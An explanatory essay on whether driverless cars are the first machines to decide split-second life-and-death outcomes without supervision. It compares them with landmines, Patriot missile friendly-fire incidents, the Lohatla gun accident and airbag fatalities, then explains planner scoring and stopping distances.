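# Machines that decide who lives and who dies in a split second, without a person supervising

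## What does it mean for a machine to decide who lives and who dies?

In a driverless car, software does all of the driving, so nobody inside has to watch the road. Like other cars, driverless cars sometimes crash, and the software keeps braking and steering until impact. Its actions in the last second can affect who gets hurt and how badly. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued about how it should behave since about 2014, the date of the earliest publication in a literature review that Hölzer cites in *Enter Technico* (2025).

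Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known statement of what is new about such machines in *The Moral Machine experiment*, a paper about an online game in which millions of people judged imagined crashes. They opened the paper's discussion section by writing that humanity had never let a machine "autonomously decide who should live and who should die" within a split second and without live supervision. They expected this to change very soon, and on ordinary roads rather than in a faraway war. Before it did, they wanted a worldwide conversation in which the public would tell carmakers and regulators what it preferred.

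To fit the claim, a machine must meet four conditions. It must make the decision itself, unlike a rifle, which only carries out its owner's decision. Somebody's life must depend on the outcome. The decision must take a fraction of a second. And the machine must act without real-time supervision, meaning that nobody is watching who could approve or stop the action before it takes effect. If any one condition were removed, examples would be easy to find. Software that ranks patients for a donor organ might qualify if there were no time limit, although doctors have time to look over its ranking. A car that brakes by itself while its driver watches the road might qualify if supervision were allowed.

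### Three senses of "decide"

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "decide", which covers at least three different things.

In the weakest sense, a machine decides when it triggers something lethal. A heavy powered gate that closes on a timer does this if somebody is standing in the way. The gate has no information about whether anyone is there, let alone who, and after an accident people would ask the manufacturer or the installer to explain what happened.

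Choosing between identified people requires much more. Hospitals face this choice whenever they have fewer treatments than patients. Quartz's *How AI changed organ donation in the US* (2023) describes a committee of seven citizens in the Pacific Northwest who chose which patients could use a life-saving machine. In interviews, the members sounded overwhelmed. One wondered what they would do if a very rich patient offered to pay for everybody who came after him in return for treatment the next day.

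The Moral Machine put a car in the committee's position and had players choose whom it should save. In one case, they decided whether it should swerve into one jaywalking teenager to save its three elderly passengers. Players knew for certain who everyone was and who would die under each choice. Awad and colleagues conceded that both assumptions were technologically unrealistic, but said they needed them to keep the project manageable. Philosophers call this kind of situation a trolley case, after a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people towards one.

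It is not clear that a real car will ever face a trolley dilemma. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in such a dilemma, while a car fast enough to be in one will probably have too little control to choose. Keeling still thinks that plausible cases exist. For example, if a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, the car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Keeling also holds that trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened, because a simplified dilemma can show which features of an action matter morally, just as the ideal gas law helps physicists understand real gases even though none of them is ideal.

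A car can also decide by distributing risk, which it does all the time. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) takes an example from a patent on lane positioning. A driverless car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To lower the total expected harm, it moves slightly away from the truck and towards the small car. Almost every time, nothing happens. Over millions of miles, though, Goodall expects truck drivers to have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, even though none of the drivers agreed to this transfer of risk.

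Ordinary people seem to regard lane position as a moral matter too. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users by moving it left or right on a screen. The exact middle gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car off the middle, towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. They did this even when asked to imagine riding in the self-driving car, where the move raised their own risk. Participants faced no real danger, so the results may overstate how much risk people would accept on a real road, but they do show that participants were weighing something besides the chance of a crash.

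Distributing risk may not count as deciding who lives and who dies, partly because a tiny risk spread over many strangers differs from the near-certain death of one person. Goodall illustrates the difference with a figure from the US Department of Transportation, which valued preventing a death at $9.4 million. Officials use such a figure to rank safety improvements, but paying that amount does not entitle anyone to kill somebody, and most people would not consult it before rescuing trapped miners.

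However, if the same traffic situation occurs a million times, some collisions will follow, and whoever set the safety distances has influenced which group suffers most of them. Krügel and Uhl discuss this idea as "statistical trolleys". They accept the arithmetic but think the comparison is incomplete, because a manoeuvre can make a crash more likely but less severe. Even with that correction, a fleet differs from a population of human drivers. Human habits vary and partly cancel out, while thousands of cars running the same software share the same tendencies. Hölzer adds that a system built to minimise total crashes could still shift danger from people inside vehicles to pedestrians and cyclists.

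### Who decided, and when

When a driverless car moves away from a truck, it carries out a design-time choice, a decision about its behaviour that people made months or years earlier. A human driver who swerves around a jaywalker usually acts on instinct. Goodall writes that an automated car instead follows software logic that programmers may have written years before the crash. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids also start from the premise that some collisions are unavoidable, so somebody has to program the response beforehand.

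The idea of a machine making such decisions predates self-driving cars. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes a self-driving ambulance that the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined in 1996. Its makers had to settle the moral question before it set out, by programming it either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if that meant crashing into pedestrians, or never to crash into pedestrians to get there faster.

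Another Google patent, which Goodall also discusses, gives an idea of what a design-time choice looks like in practice. A driverless car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light. It could move into the left lane for a better view, at some small risk. For each bad thing that might happen, the software multiplies a magnitude by a probability to get a penalty:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
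|---|---|---|---|
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses the view from a camera in its current position | 10 | 10% | 1 |

With these numbers, a very small chance of hitting a pedestrian counts as much as a fair chance of losing a camera view. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples and that a working system might use others, but every system of this kind needs some magnitude for hitting a pedestrian. A person chose the 100,000 in advance, and the car instantly multiplies it by the chance of a collision. Krügel and Uhl point out that Google's patents don't specify who sets the magnitudes or how.

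The choice of whose risk to count also falls mainly to designers at present, according to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026). They ran a motion planner, the part of the software that picks the car's path, through the same 683 simulated traffic scenarios under different settings. An "egoistic" setting minimised only the risk to the car itself, while a "collective" setting averaged the car's risk with the risk to everyone else. In a left turn at a T-junction, for example, the egoistic car went first, while the collective car stopped and let another vehicle pass. Across all the scenarios, switching from egoistic to collective raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. These figures are computed risks, not injuries, and might be quite different in real traffic because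 the other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car.

Many modern driving systems learn from data and contain no written rule about pedestrians, but people still shape their behaviour by designing the training. Keeling accepts that such systems defeat proposals to give the car an explicit formula for crashes. In simulations for *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a learned driver with no ethical constraints tried to overtake a cyclist at the first opportunity and left an uncomfortably small gap. A driver trained under such constraints kept its distance and stayed behind. Designers choose what the training penalises, but they can predict the result less well than with a written rule, so they have to test how the trained system behaves.

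The philosopher John Harris, as Nyholm reports, objects to cars that would "target" some people and spare others, because life-and-death decisions belong in slow and careful legal and moral deliberation. Choices made while designing the car leave time for this. The car has only a split second, but its makers and regulators have months to argue, if they choose to use them. Harris's objection still applies to a car that sorts people into kinds on the spot and treats them accordingly, because then the makers have settled only the general policy and the machine picks the person.

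### Who is watching

Whether a car meets the condition about supervision depends on its kind of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and only the line between Levels 2 and 3 matters here. Up to Level 2, the car has driver assistance. The person is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly, according to PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines this as a system that performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, so the person is not driving then, even in the driver's seat.

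Supervision comes in degrees. Some driver assistance features propose a lane change and carry it out only if the driver confirms it with the indicator. Other systems keep the car in its lane and at a safe distance while the driver watches, and they act unless the driver overrides them. The less time the driver has to react, the less useful this override is, and a driver who has dozed off has in effect consented to whatever the car does. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi can neither approve a swerve nor override it, so no one supervises that swerve.

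British law draws the same line. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. In *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, the law firm Slaughter and May infers that "hands off, eyes on" steering should fail this test, because the driver is watching in order to intervene. The official text still marks this part of the Act as not in force.

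People can be heavily involved in a journey without supervising the car's split-second decisions. The Act provides for features with a "user-in-charge", whom the car can prompt to take over. The car must keep driving safely while that person gets ready, and must cope if the person never responds, so the prompt doesn't give anyone the chance to stop a sudden manoeuvre. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act allows for licensed operators who are generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems. American companies already employ remote staff. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* notes that SAE International's standard separates remote assistance from remote driving. Remote assistance means guiding a car that is stuck or cannot work out how to proceed, without driving it moment by moment. Sataua's *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after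 California ban* (2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, prefers to call such cars "highly automated" because of all the people working behind the scenes.

### Driverless service today

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in many American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its cars to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By November the company was reporting more than half a million rides a week, Sataua writes, all on surface streets after it paused its freeway trips. That figure is believable given the California regulator's data, in which Hubbard found 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week (*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But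 Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger. On those miles, the famous dilemma of whether to protect the passenger or a pedestrian cannot arise, because everyone whose safety depends on the software is outside the car.

Awad and colleagues ran their survey before any of this. They described its results as a baseline and thought opinions might well change once cars began making such decisions and people had died.

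## Had any machine done this before driverless cars?

Machines were killing people without a human decision at the moment of death long before driverless cars existed. During the American Civil War, Confederate soldiers buried artillery shells with fuses that went off under pressure. Anti-personnel mines still work in much the same way. A footstep pushes down a plate, which sets off a detonator, and the charge explodes almost at once. Nobody is watching who could stop it, and whoever laid the mine may have left years earlier. Most of the people killed or injured by mines in recent years have been civilians.

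Awad and colleagues claim that humanity had never allowed a machine to decide who lives and who dies in a split second, without a person supervising. Mines disprove this if deciding only means triggering a death, but they decide only in that weak sense because they respond only to weight. Most of the world's governments joined a 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, largely because a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child. Other machines in use before 2018 responded to more than pressure, and some came much closer to making the kind of decision the claim describes.

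### Weapons that choose a target

In 1943 both Germany and the United States began using torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The crew chose when to fire and in which direction, but the torpedo's homing system determined which vessel it would hit. The torpedo could also turn back towards the submarine that had launched it, so German crews dived deep and kept quiet after firing. During the Cold War the US Navy went further with CAPTOR, a mine moored in deep water with a homing torpedo inside. It listened for submarines, ignored surface ships, and released the torpedo when it detected a target. CAPTOR was an autonomous weapon system by any ordinary definition, because once the navy had laid it, it could attack without further human action.

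Phalanx, a ship's gun that the US Navy introduced around 1980, has only seconds to act, whereas a torpedo chases its target for minutes. It combines a radar with a six-barrelled 20 mm gun and is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, its computer searches for fast objects on course to hit the ship, determines which are threats, opens fire, and corrects its aim by tracking its own shells. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so although the crew can switch the gun off, they have little time to judge a particular target.

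Phalanx guns have hit friendly ships and aircraft. In a 1989 exercise, the gun on the USS El Paso destroyed a target drone, then fired again at the wreckage as it fell towards the sea. Some shells struck the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx locked on to an American aircraft towing a practice target, instead of the target itself, and shot the aircraft down. Both crew members ejected and survived. In each case the gun fired at something that met its criteria, which did not cover who else was nearby.

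### The Patriot missile in 2003

The best-documented military case is the Patriot, a US Army missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

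Safeguard would have fired in a nuclear war, when a mistaken launch was an acceptable risk. The Patriot works at much lower altitudes, in air full of friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but changed its mind during the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for crews to work through each interception. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode. According to him, the Army instead reduced its crews' experience and training.

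On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several failures combined. The Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

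The Patriot's crew fired that missile themselves, with about a minute to decide. They followed their rules of engagement, and the Army had trained them to react fast and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but by this it means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that a machine was acting alone. The Tornado is therefore a weak example of a machine's decision, because people made the decision, though they relied almost entirely on what the machine displayed.

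The loss of a US Navy F/A-18 soon afterwards is a better example. Commanders had responded to the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, which let them check a target again before anything could fire. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, where a ready launcher fires at once, and the first available launcher fired. When the Patriot missile turned on its own seeker, it found no ballistic missile, so it homed in on the F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

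Nobody in that chain intended to fire at anything, but an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. On that view, the F/A-18 case counts as unsupervised even though several people were on duty.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted three aircrew lost in the two incidents and identified three main shortfalls. First, the electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft. Third, the operating method was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles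 in about 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The roughly 60 Patriot units in the field may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate was likely to produce a tragedy.

The board still judged the Patriot a substantial success at its main job, since it probably stopped all nine missiles. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. An earlier Army briefing had gone further and recommended running the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

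### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 15 others at a training ground in Lohatla. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a break in the link between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same fault had appeared in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it. The accident has still become a common example of a robot weapon turning on its crew.

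*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that a police investigation also cleared the software. The gun swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds. It stood in a row of eight guns, all facing north and 20 metres apart, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). A turn of that size would have pointed it along the row. Technicians had just finished repairing it. The defence minister told parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, which is hard to reconcile with two seconds, and the details remain uncertain. In a statement on Politicsweb, *Release Lohatlha report*, an opposition party complained that the government had completed the full report without making it public.

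On the available evidence, the deaths resulted from a mechanical failure, not a decision by the gun. An engineer whom Engelbrecht interviewed believed that someone had left off the end-stops, metal barriers that should have kept the gun from turning outside a set arc. If he was right, fitting them would have saved the soldiers without any change to the software.

### How the airbag came to kill children

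The airbag is the most serious challenge to the 2018 claim. Ordinary families use it, and its controller decides whether to fire before anyone in the car can react. General Motors offered airbags in up to 10,000 of its cars in the mid-1970s, and Mercedes-Benz brought them back in its 1985 models, according to *Special Crash Investigations*, a history by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

An electronic airbag controller decides whether to fire by measuring how quickly the car is slowing down and adding up the readings to find how much speed it has lost. Hard braking slows a car at roughly the strength of gravity, which takes only about 0.1 metres per second off its speed in 10 milliseconds. A crash that slows it 20 times as hard takes off about 2 metres per second in the same time. The controller also checks the pattern of the readings, because hitting a kerb produces a sharp jolt but little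 lasting loss of speed.

Bosch, which makes airbag controllers, says its software needs 10 milliseconds to tell a dangerous crash from hard braking or a bump against a parked car, and that the airbag is full within 30 milliseconds, WardsAuto reports. NHTSA says front airbags usually deploy in crashes equivalent to hitting a solid wall at 8 to 14 mph or more. Hitting a parked car of similar size at 16 to 28 mph is about as severe.

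That rule used measurements of the crash but none of the person in the seat. Early airbags inflated the same way for everyone, with enough force to stop an adult who was not wearing a seat belt. This made some sense when the US government adopted its automatic protection requirement in 1984, because only 14% of drivers had worn seat belts the year before. But anyone very close to the bag when it opened could receive a fatal blow. In one California crash in 1995, the car slowed by less than 10 mph, but the airbag killed a five-month-old girl whose parents had strapped her correctly into a rear-facing seat.

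NHTSA investigators found that airbag deaths kept happening in the same few situations. Rear-facing infant seats put a baby's head next to the bag. Short drivers, most of them women, sat close to the steering wheel. Children without proper belts slid forward when the driver braked, and the inflating bag hit them. That last situation accounts for 115 of the 183 children killed by passenger bags. Many of the dead would have lived if they had worn a belt or sat in the back, but 27 of the 92 adult drivers killed were wearing their belts properly.

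The official count appears in NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009). By 1 January 2009, investigators had confirmed that airbags killed 296 people in the United States, of whom 191 were children, 92 were adult drivers and 13 were adult passengers. Deaths peaked at 52 in 1997. Over the same period, airbags saved an estimated 28,244 lives. Dividing the figures by seat gives a less comfortable picture:

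| Airbag | Estimated lives saved | People killed by the bag | Lives saved for each death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's | 23,127 | 100 (92 adults, 8 children) | 231 |
| Front passenger's | 5,117 | 196 (13 adults, 183 children) | 26 |

The count of deaths is more reliable than the estimate of lives saved, because investigators examined each death individually, while the estimate comes from a statistical comparison of crashes with and without airbags. Any plausible error is still small compared with the ratio of 231 to 1.

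The early ratio was much worse for passengers. By November 1996, NHTSA estimated that passenger bags had saved 164 people, mostly adults and teenagers, but its investigators had already found 31 crashes in which one killed a child. The agency called this "a serious dilemma". It could not treat the deaths as bad luck, because a powerful bag protected large people without belts and endangered small ones, so choosing the bag's power also meant choosing how to distribute the risk.

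### How regulators changed the firing rule

In 1991, investigators confirmed the first airbag death, and Congress passed a law that would require airbags in both front seats of every new car. The regulator therefore had to make airbags safer while they were already in use and becoming more common. Its first measures did not change the rule for when an airbag fires. From 1995, manufacturers could fit an off switch in vehicles with no usable back seat, and in 1996 the regulator ordered more prominent warning labels.

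In March 1997 NHTSA made weaker airbags easier to approve by letting carmakers test them on a sled that imitates a crash, instead of driving a whole car into a barrier. It had predicted that airbag power would fall by 20% to 35%. In the redesigned bags, peak pressure fell by 13% to 16%, and pressure rose 24% to 30% more slowly. Later that year, owners with good reason could apply to have an off switch installed, for example if a child needed medical monitoring in the front seat.

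A rule of May 2000 finally made the occupant a factor in how airbags deploy. It required airbags that posed less risk to small adults and young children, starting with 2003 models and covering all new light vehicles by September 2007. Manufacturers could meet it by measuring the weight on the seat, turning the bag off for a child, or inflating it less forcefully in a milder crash. NHTSA describes the newer systems as determining "whether, when and how much to deploy". Anything that adds or removes weight on the seat can cause the system to mistake an adult for a child or a child for an adult.

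Deaths fell to two in 2007 and one in 2008. By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed no child deaths in vehicles from the 2004 model year or later. The technology explains only part of the decline. In one survey, the share of parents who thought the front seat of a car with a passenger airbag was safe for children aged eight or younger fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% by 2002. Parents seem to have acted on this. In crash records from three states, the share of children aged three or younger riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001.

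Parents could protect a child from an airbag by moving her to the back seat, but pedestrians have no comparable way to protect themselves from a driverless car's software.

### Emergency brakes and defibrillators

Carmakers were fitting automatic emergency braking to ordinary cars well before 2018. It uses radar or cameras to detect obstacles, and brakes if the driver does not react in time. Some versions recognise pedestrians and cyclists. The system decides within a fraction of a second and can endanger people as well as save them, because a car that brakes for a false alarm may be hit from behind. But it is a form of driver assistance, and the driver can usually override it by steering or pressing the accelerator.

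An implanted defibrillator is a device under a patient's skin that monitors the heart and shocks it if it detects a deadly rhythm. Surgeons first implanted one in a person in 1980. Nobody approves each shock, and the patient is often already unconscious. A shock withheld by mistake can be fatal, and an unnecessary one is painful and occasionally dangerous. But the device usually takes several seconds to confirm the rhythm and charge, so it is too slow to fit the 2018 claim. It also acts on only one person, who normally agreed to the operation, and a doctor adjusts its settings for that patient.

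### Which parts of the claim survive?

The table compares these machines against the four conditions in the 2018 claim and two others: whether the machine can tell people apart and whether it puts the public at risk.

| Machine | Decides by itself | Lives depend on it | Acts in a fraction of a second | No real-time supervision | Tells one person from another | Puts the public at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
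| Landmine | Only triggers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Homing torpedo | Yes, after launch | Yes | No, minutes | Yes, for early types | No | Sometimes, on merchant ships |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No, seconds | Crew can switch it off | No | Rarely |
| Patriot, Tornado | No, crew fired | Yes | No, about a minute | No | No | No |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Yes | Yes | Launch was automatic once ready | In name only | No | No |
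| South African gun | No, it broke | Yes | About two seconds or less | Crew could not stop it | No | No |
| Early airbag | Yes, by a fixed rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Newer airbag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly, by size or position | Yes |
| Emergency braking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Driver can override it | Some types recognise pedestrians | Yes |
| Implanted defibrillator | Yes | Yes | No, seconds | Yes | No, one patient | Only the patient |

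Taken literally, the claim is false. An airbag meets all four conditions, and by 2009 about 212 million registered American vehicles had one on the passenger side. The part about war is also false, because the Patriot had brought lethal automation to a distant theatre of operations more than a decade before the Moral Machine went online. The claim is false even if "allowed" means knowingly permitted. South Africa never allowed its gun to fire at the crews beside it, but the American government knowingly kept passenger airbags on the road while they were killing children, because they were saving more people than they killed.

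In defence of the claim, "who should live and who should die" suggests a comparison between people, which an airbag controller never makes. It deals with one seat at a time and exists to protect the person sitting there. When it kills a child, it has failed at that purpose, not sacrificed the child for somebody else. Awad and colleagues also open their paper by describing machines that distribute whatever harm they cannot eliminate, and they say that cars will have to divide risk between the people on the road even when harm is only possible. On that reading, their sentence is about machines that divide danger among several people, and an airbag is a poor counterexample.

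A sceptic can answer that airbags did divide risk between large people and small ones. Engineers set the bag's power years before any particular crash, and the results appeared only in the statistics. Goodall's driverless car works the same way when it edges away from a truck and towards a small car. If that counts as deciding who is put at risk, so does designing an airbag. Hawley adds a more practical complaint. He wonders whether enthusiasts for self-driving cars know the history of older automated systems or think it no longer applies.

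People were designing fast, unsupervised machines with built-in choices between groups of people decades before 2018, and calling driverless cars unprecedented makes it easier to ignore what makers learned from those earlier machines. But at the moment of a crash, a driverless car, unlike an airbag, can protect the driver by turning the wheel and putting a stranger in more danger. It also has to judge from its sensors who is nearby and what they are about to do.

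None of these earlier machines interpreted a public scene without supervision and then chose among manoeuvres that would put different strangers at risk. The weapons that interpreted their surroundings operated in places their users had chosen, usually against military targets, and the Patriot became dangerous to its own side when many friendly aircraft were flying. Emergency braking comes closest to the driverless car because it interpreted public streets, but a driver was supposed to be supervising, and the system could do little except slow the car.

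Only that combination was new, and even this claim depends on what driverless cars do in practice. If a car only brakes for whatever is in front of it, it makes much the same decision as earlier emergency braking systems, but without a supervising driver.

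## What does a driverless car work out in the last second before a crash?

In the last second before a crash, a driverless car repeats the same routine it has run since the trip began. It locates everything nearby, predicts where each thing is going, generates possible paths for itself, scores them and follows the one with the best score. If each round takes a tenth of a second, as in some research simulations, the car has time for about ten rounds. The scoring mainly determines how the car divides danger between people.

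### From sensors to brakes

A driverless car first senses what is around it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company's cars combine three kinds of sensor. Cameras pick up signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar measures distances with lasers to give the precise shape of the surroundings. Radar tracks how fast things are moving, even through fog or heavy rain. The car also carries a detailed map, so its computer can focus on whatever is new or moving.

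The software then classifies what it has detected, for example as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a truck. A mistake here affects every later step, because the software should predict very different movements for a pedestrian and a plastic bag. An Uber test car's software repeatedly reclassified a woman before the car killed her in Arizona in 2018.

The car then predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) used a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. The more that spread overlaps with the space the car plans to occupy, the higher the chance of a collision.

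A planner can generate its own options by picking many possible end points that differ in speed and position across the road, then computing a smooth path to each. It throws out paths that the car could not physically follow or that would hit something, scores the rest, and selects the one with the best score. *RACP* (2024), a paper on planning under uncertainty, describes this approach as widely used. Controllers then turn the chosen path into steering and braking.

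Waymo's cars go through a similar sequence, although trained networks carry out most of the steps. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the system combines the sensor data into a set of objects, and another predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate validation layer then checks those paths. Waymo also uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images using general knowledge. It might recognise that a vehicle ahead is on fire and prompt the car to turn around, even if the lane looks clear. But Waymo says that such models are too slow for real-time control, so the car can't rely on one in the last second before a crash.

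### How the software scores a path

Most scoring functions balance safety against progress and comfort. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner adds up scores for risk, slow progress and harsh movements on each path, and the car takes the path with the lowest total. Like the penalties in Google's patent, risk is a probability multiplied by a magnitude, in this case the harm a collision would do.

The researchers scored harm from 0 to 1 and estimated it from American crash records, using the speeds and masses of both parties, the angle between them and the area of impact. They deliberately left out personal characteristics such as age and gender.

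The formula assigns more of the change in speed to the lighter party in a collision. When a 2,000 kg car hits a 70 kg pedestrian, about 97% of the change goes to the pedestrian and 3% to the car. A planner that counts only harm to its own passengers would therefore treat hitting a pedestrian as almost harmless, even though nobody had written a rule telling it to disregard pedestrians.

NAVSIM, a benchmark on which many research groups test driving software, uses a different kind of score. *Vault* (2026) gives the formula for the first version, which in words is:

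*score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12*

Each component lies between 0 and 1. The first two are gates, meaning that a zero in either makes the whole score zero. The time-to-collision component is zero if the car would hit something within a second at its current speed and heading. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the extended version of the score, which adds gates for breaking traffic rules by running a red light or driving in the wrong direction.

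In *iPad* (2025), a path that hits another road user loses all twelve points, while one that fails the comfort test loses only two. A path fails the comfort test if its acceleration changes faster than 8.37 metres per second cubed. In an emergency stop, a car that goes from no braking to hard braking of 7 m/s² in half a second changes its acceleration at 14 metres per second cubed. That path fails the comfort test, but it can still score higher than one that ends in a collision.

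The weights also determine how much danger the car may put other people in to make progress. Suppose one path goes ahead at full speed and fails the time-to-collision test, while another slows down and passes it, and both are comfortable. Under the standard weights, the cautious path wins if it makes any progress at all. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports that one system, Qwen-Drive, uses weights of 6 for progress, 4 for time to collision and 2 for comfort. With those weights, the cautious path wins only if it gets more than a third as far as the fast one. The developers may have wanted only a car that doesn't drive too slowly, but the people it passes would bear some of the risk.

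*iPad* gives a score of zero for hitting a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle, and 0.5 for hitting a static object, regardless of the speed of the impact. In an unavoidable collision, where every path hits somebody, every path may therefore score zero, even if one leads to a bump at walking pace and another to a fatal crash. Only at-fault collisions count, and *FlowR2A* (2026) defines these as hitting something with the front of the car, hitting something stationary, or colliding sideways while straddling lanes or off the drivable area. NAVSIM exists to compare research systems, so commercial cars may use very different scores.

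In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), a simulated car lost 10 points in training for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also lost 15 for leaving the road, so this part of the training penalized driving into an empty field as heavily as running somebody over. The researchers added a separate penalty for risk to other people, but a developer who used only the basic points would have penalized the two equally, probably without noticing.

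### Twelve metres to stop

A driverless car's options in the last second depend mostly on its speed. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a car that takes 0.2 seconds to respond travels 2.7 metres before its brakes take effect. If it then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs another 12.8 metres to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration), for a total of about 15.5 metres. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 20.1 metres before braking and needs about 33 metres in total.

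Now suppose that a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. Neither driver can stop in time:

| | Driverless car | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.2 s | 1.5 s |
| Distance left for braking | 9.3 m | None |
| Time until impact | 1.1 s | 0.9 s |
| Speed at impact | About 7 m/s (16 mph) | 13.4 m/s (30 mph) |

Because energy rises with the square of speed, braking sooner means the driverless car hits the pedestrian with only about 27% of the energy of a car that brakes later. It does this without comparing anyone's life with anyone else's.

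Swerving would be much less reliable. Even if the car could accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² as soon as the 0.2 seconds had passed, it would move only about 1.2 metres to the side before it reached her. Braking hard while swerving would also leave its tyres less grip for turning. Himmelreich's doubt that a fast car has enough control to make a meaningful choice looks reasonable in this case. Driving more slowly beforehand would have helped more, because at 26 mph instead of 30 the car would have stopped just short of her.

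### Brake or swerve?

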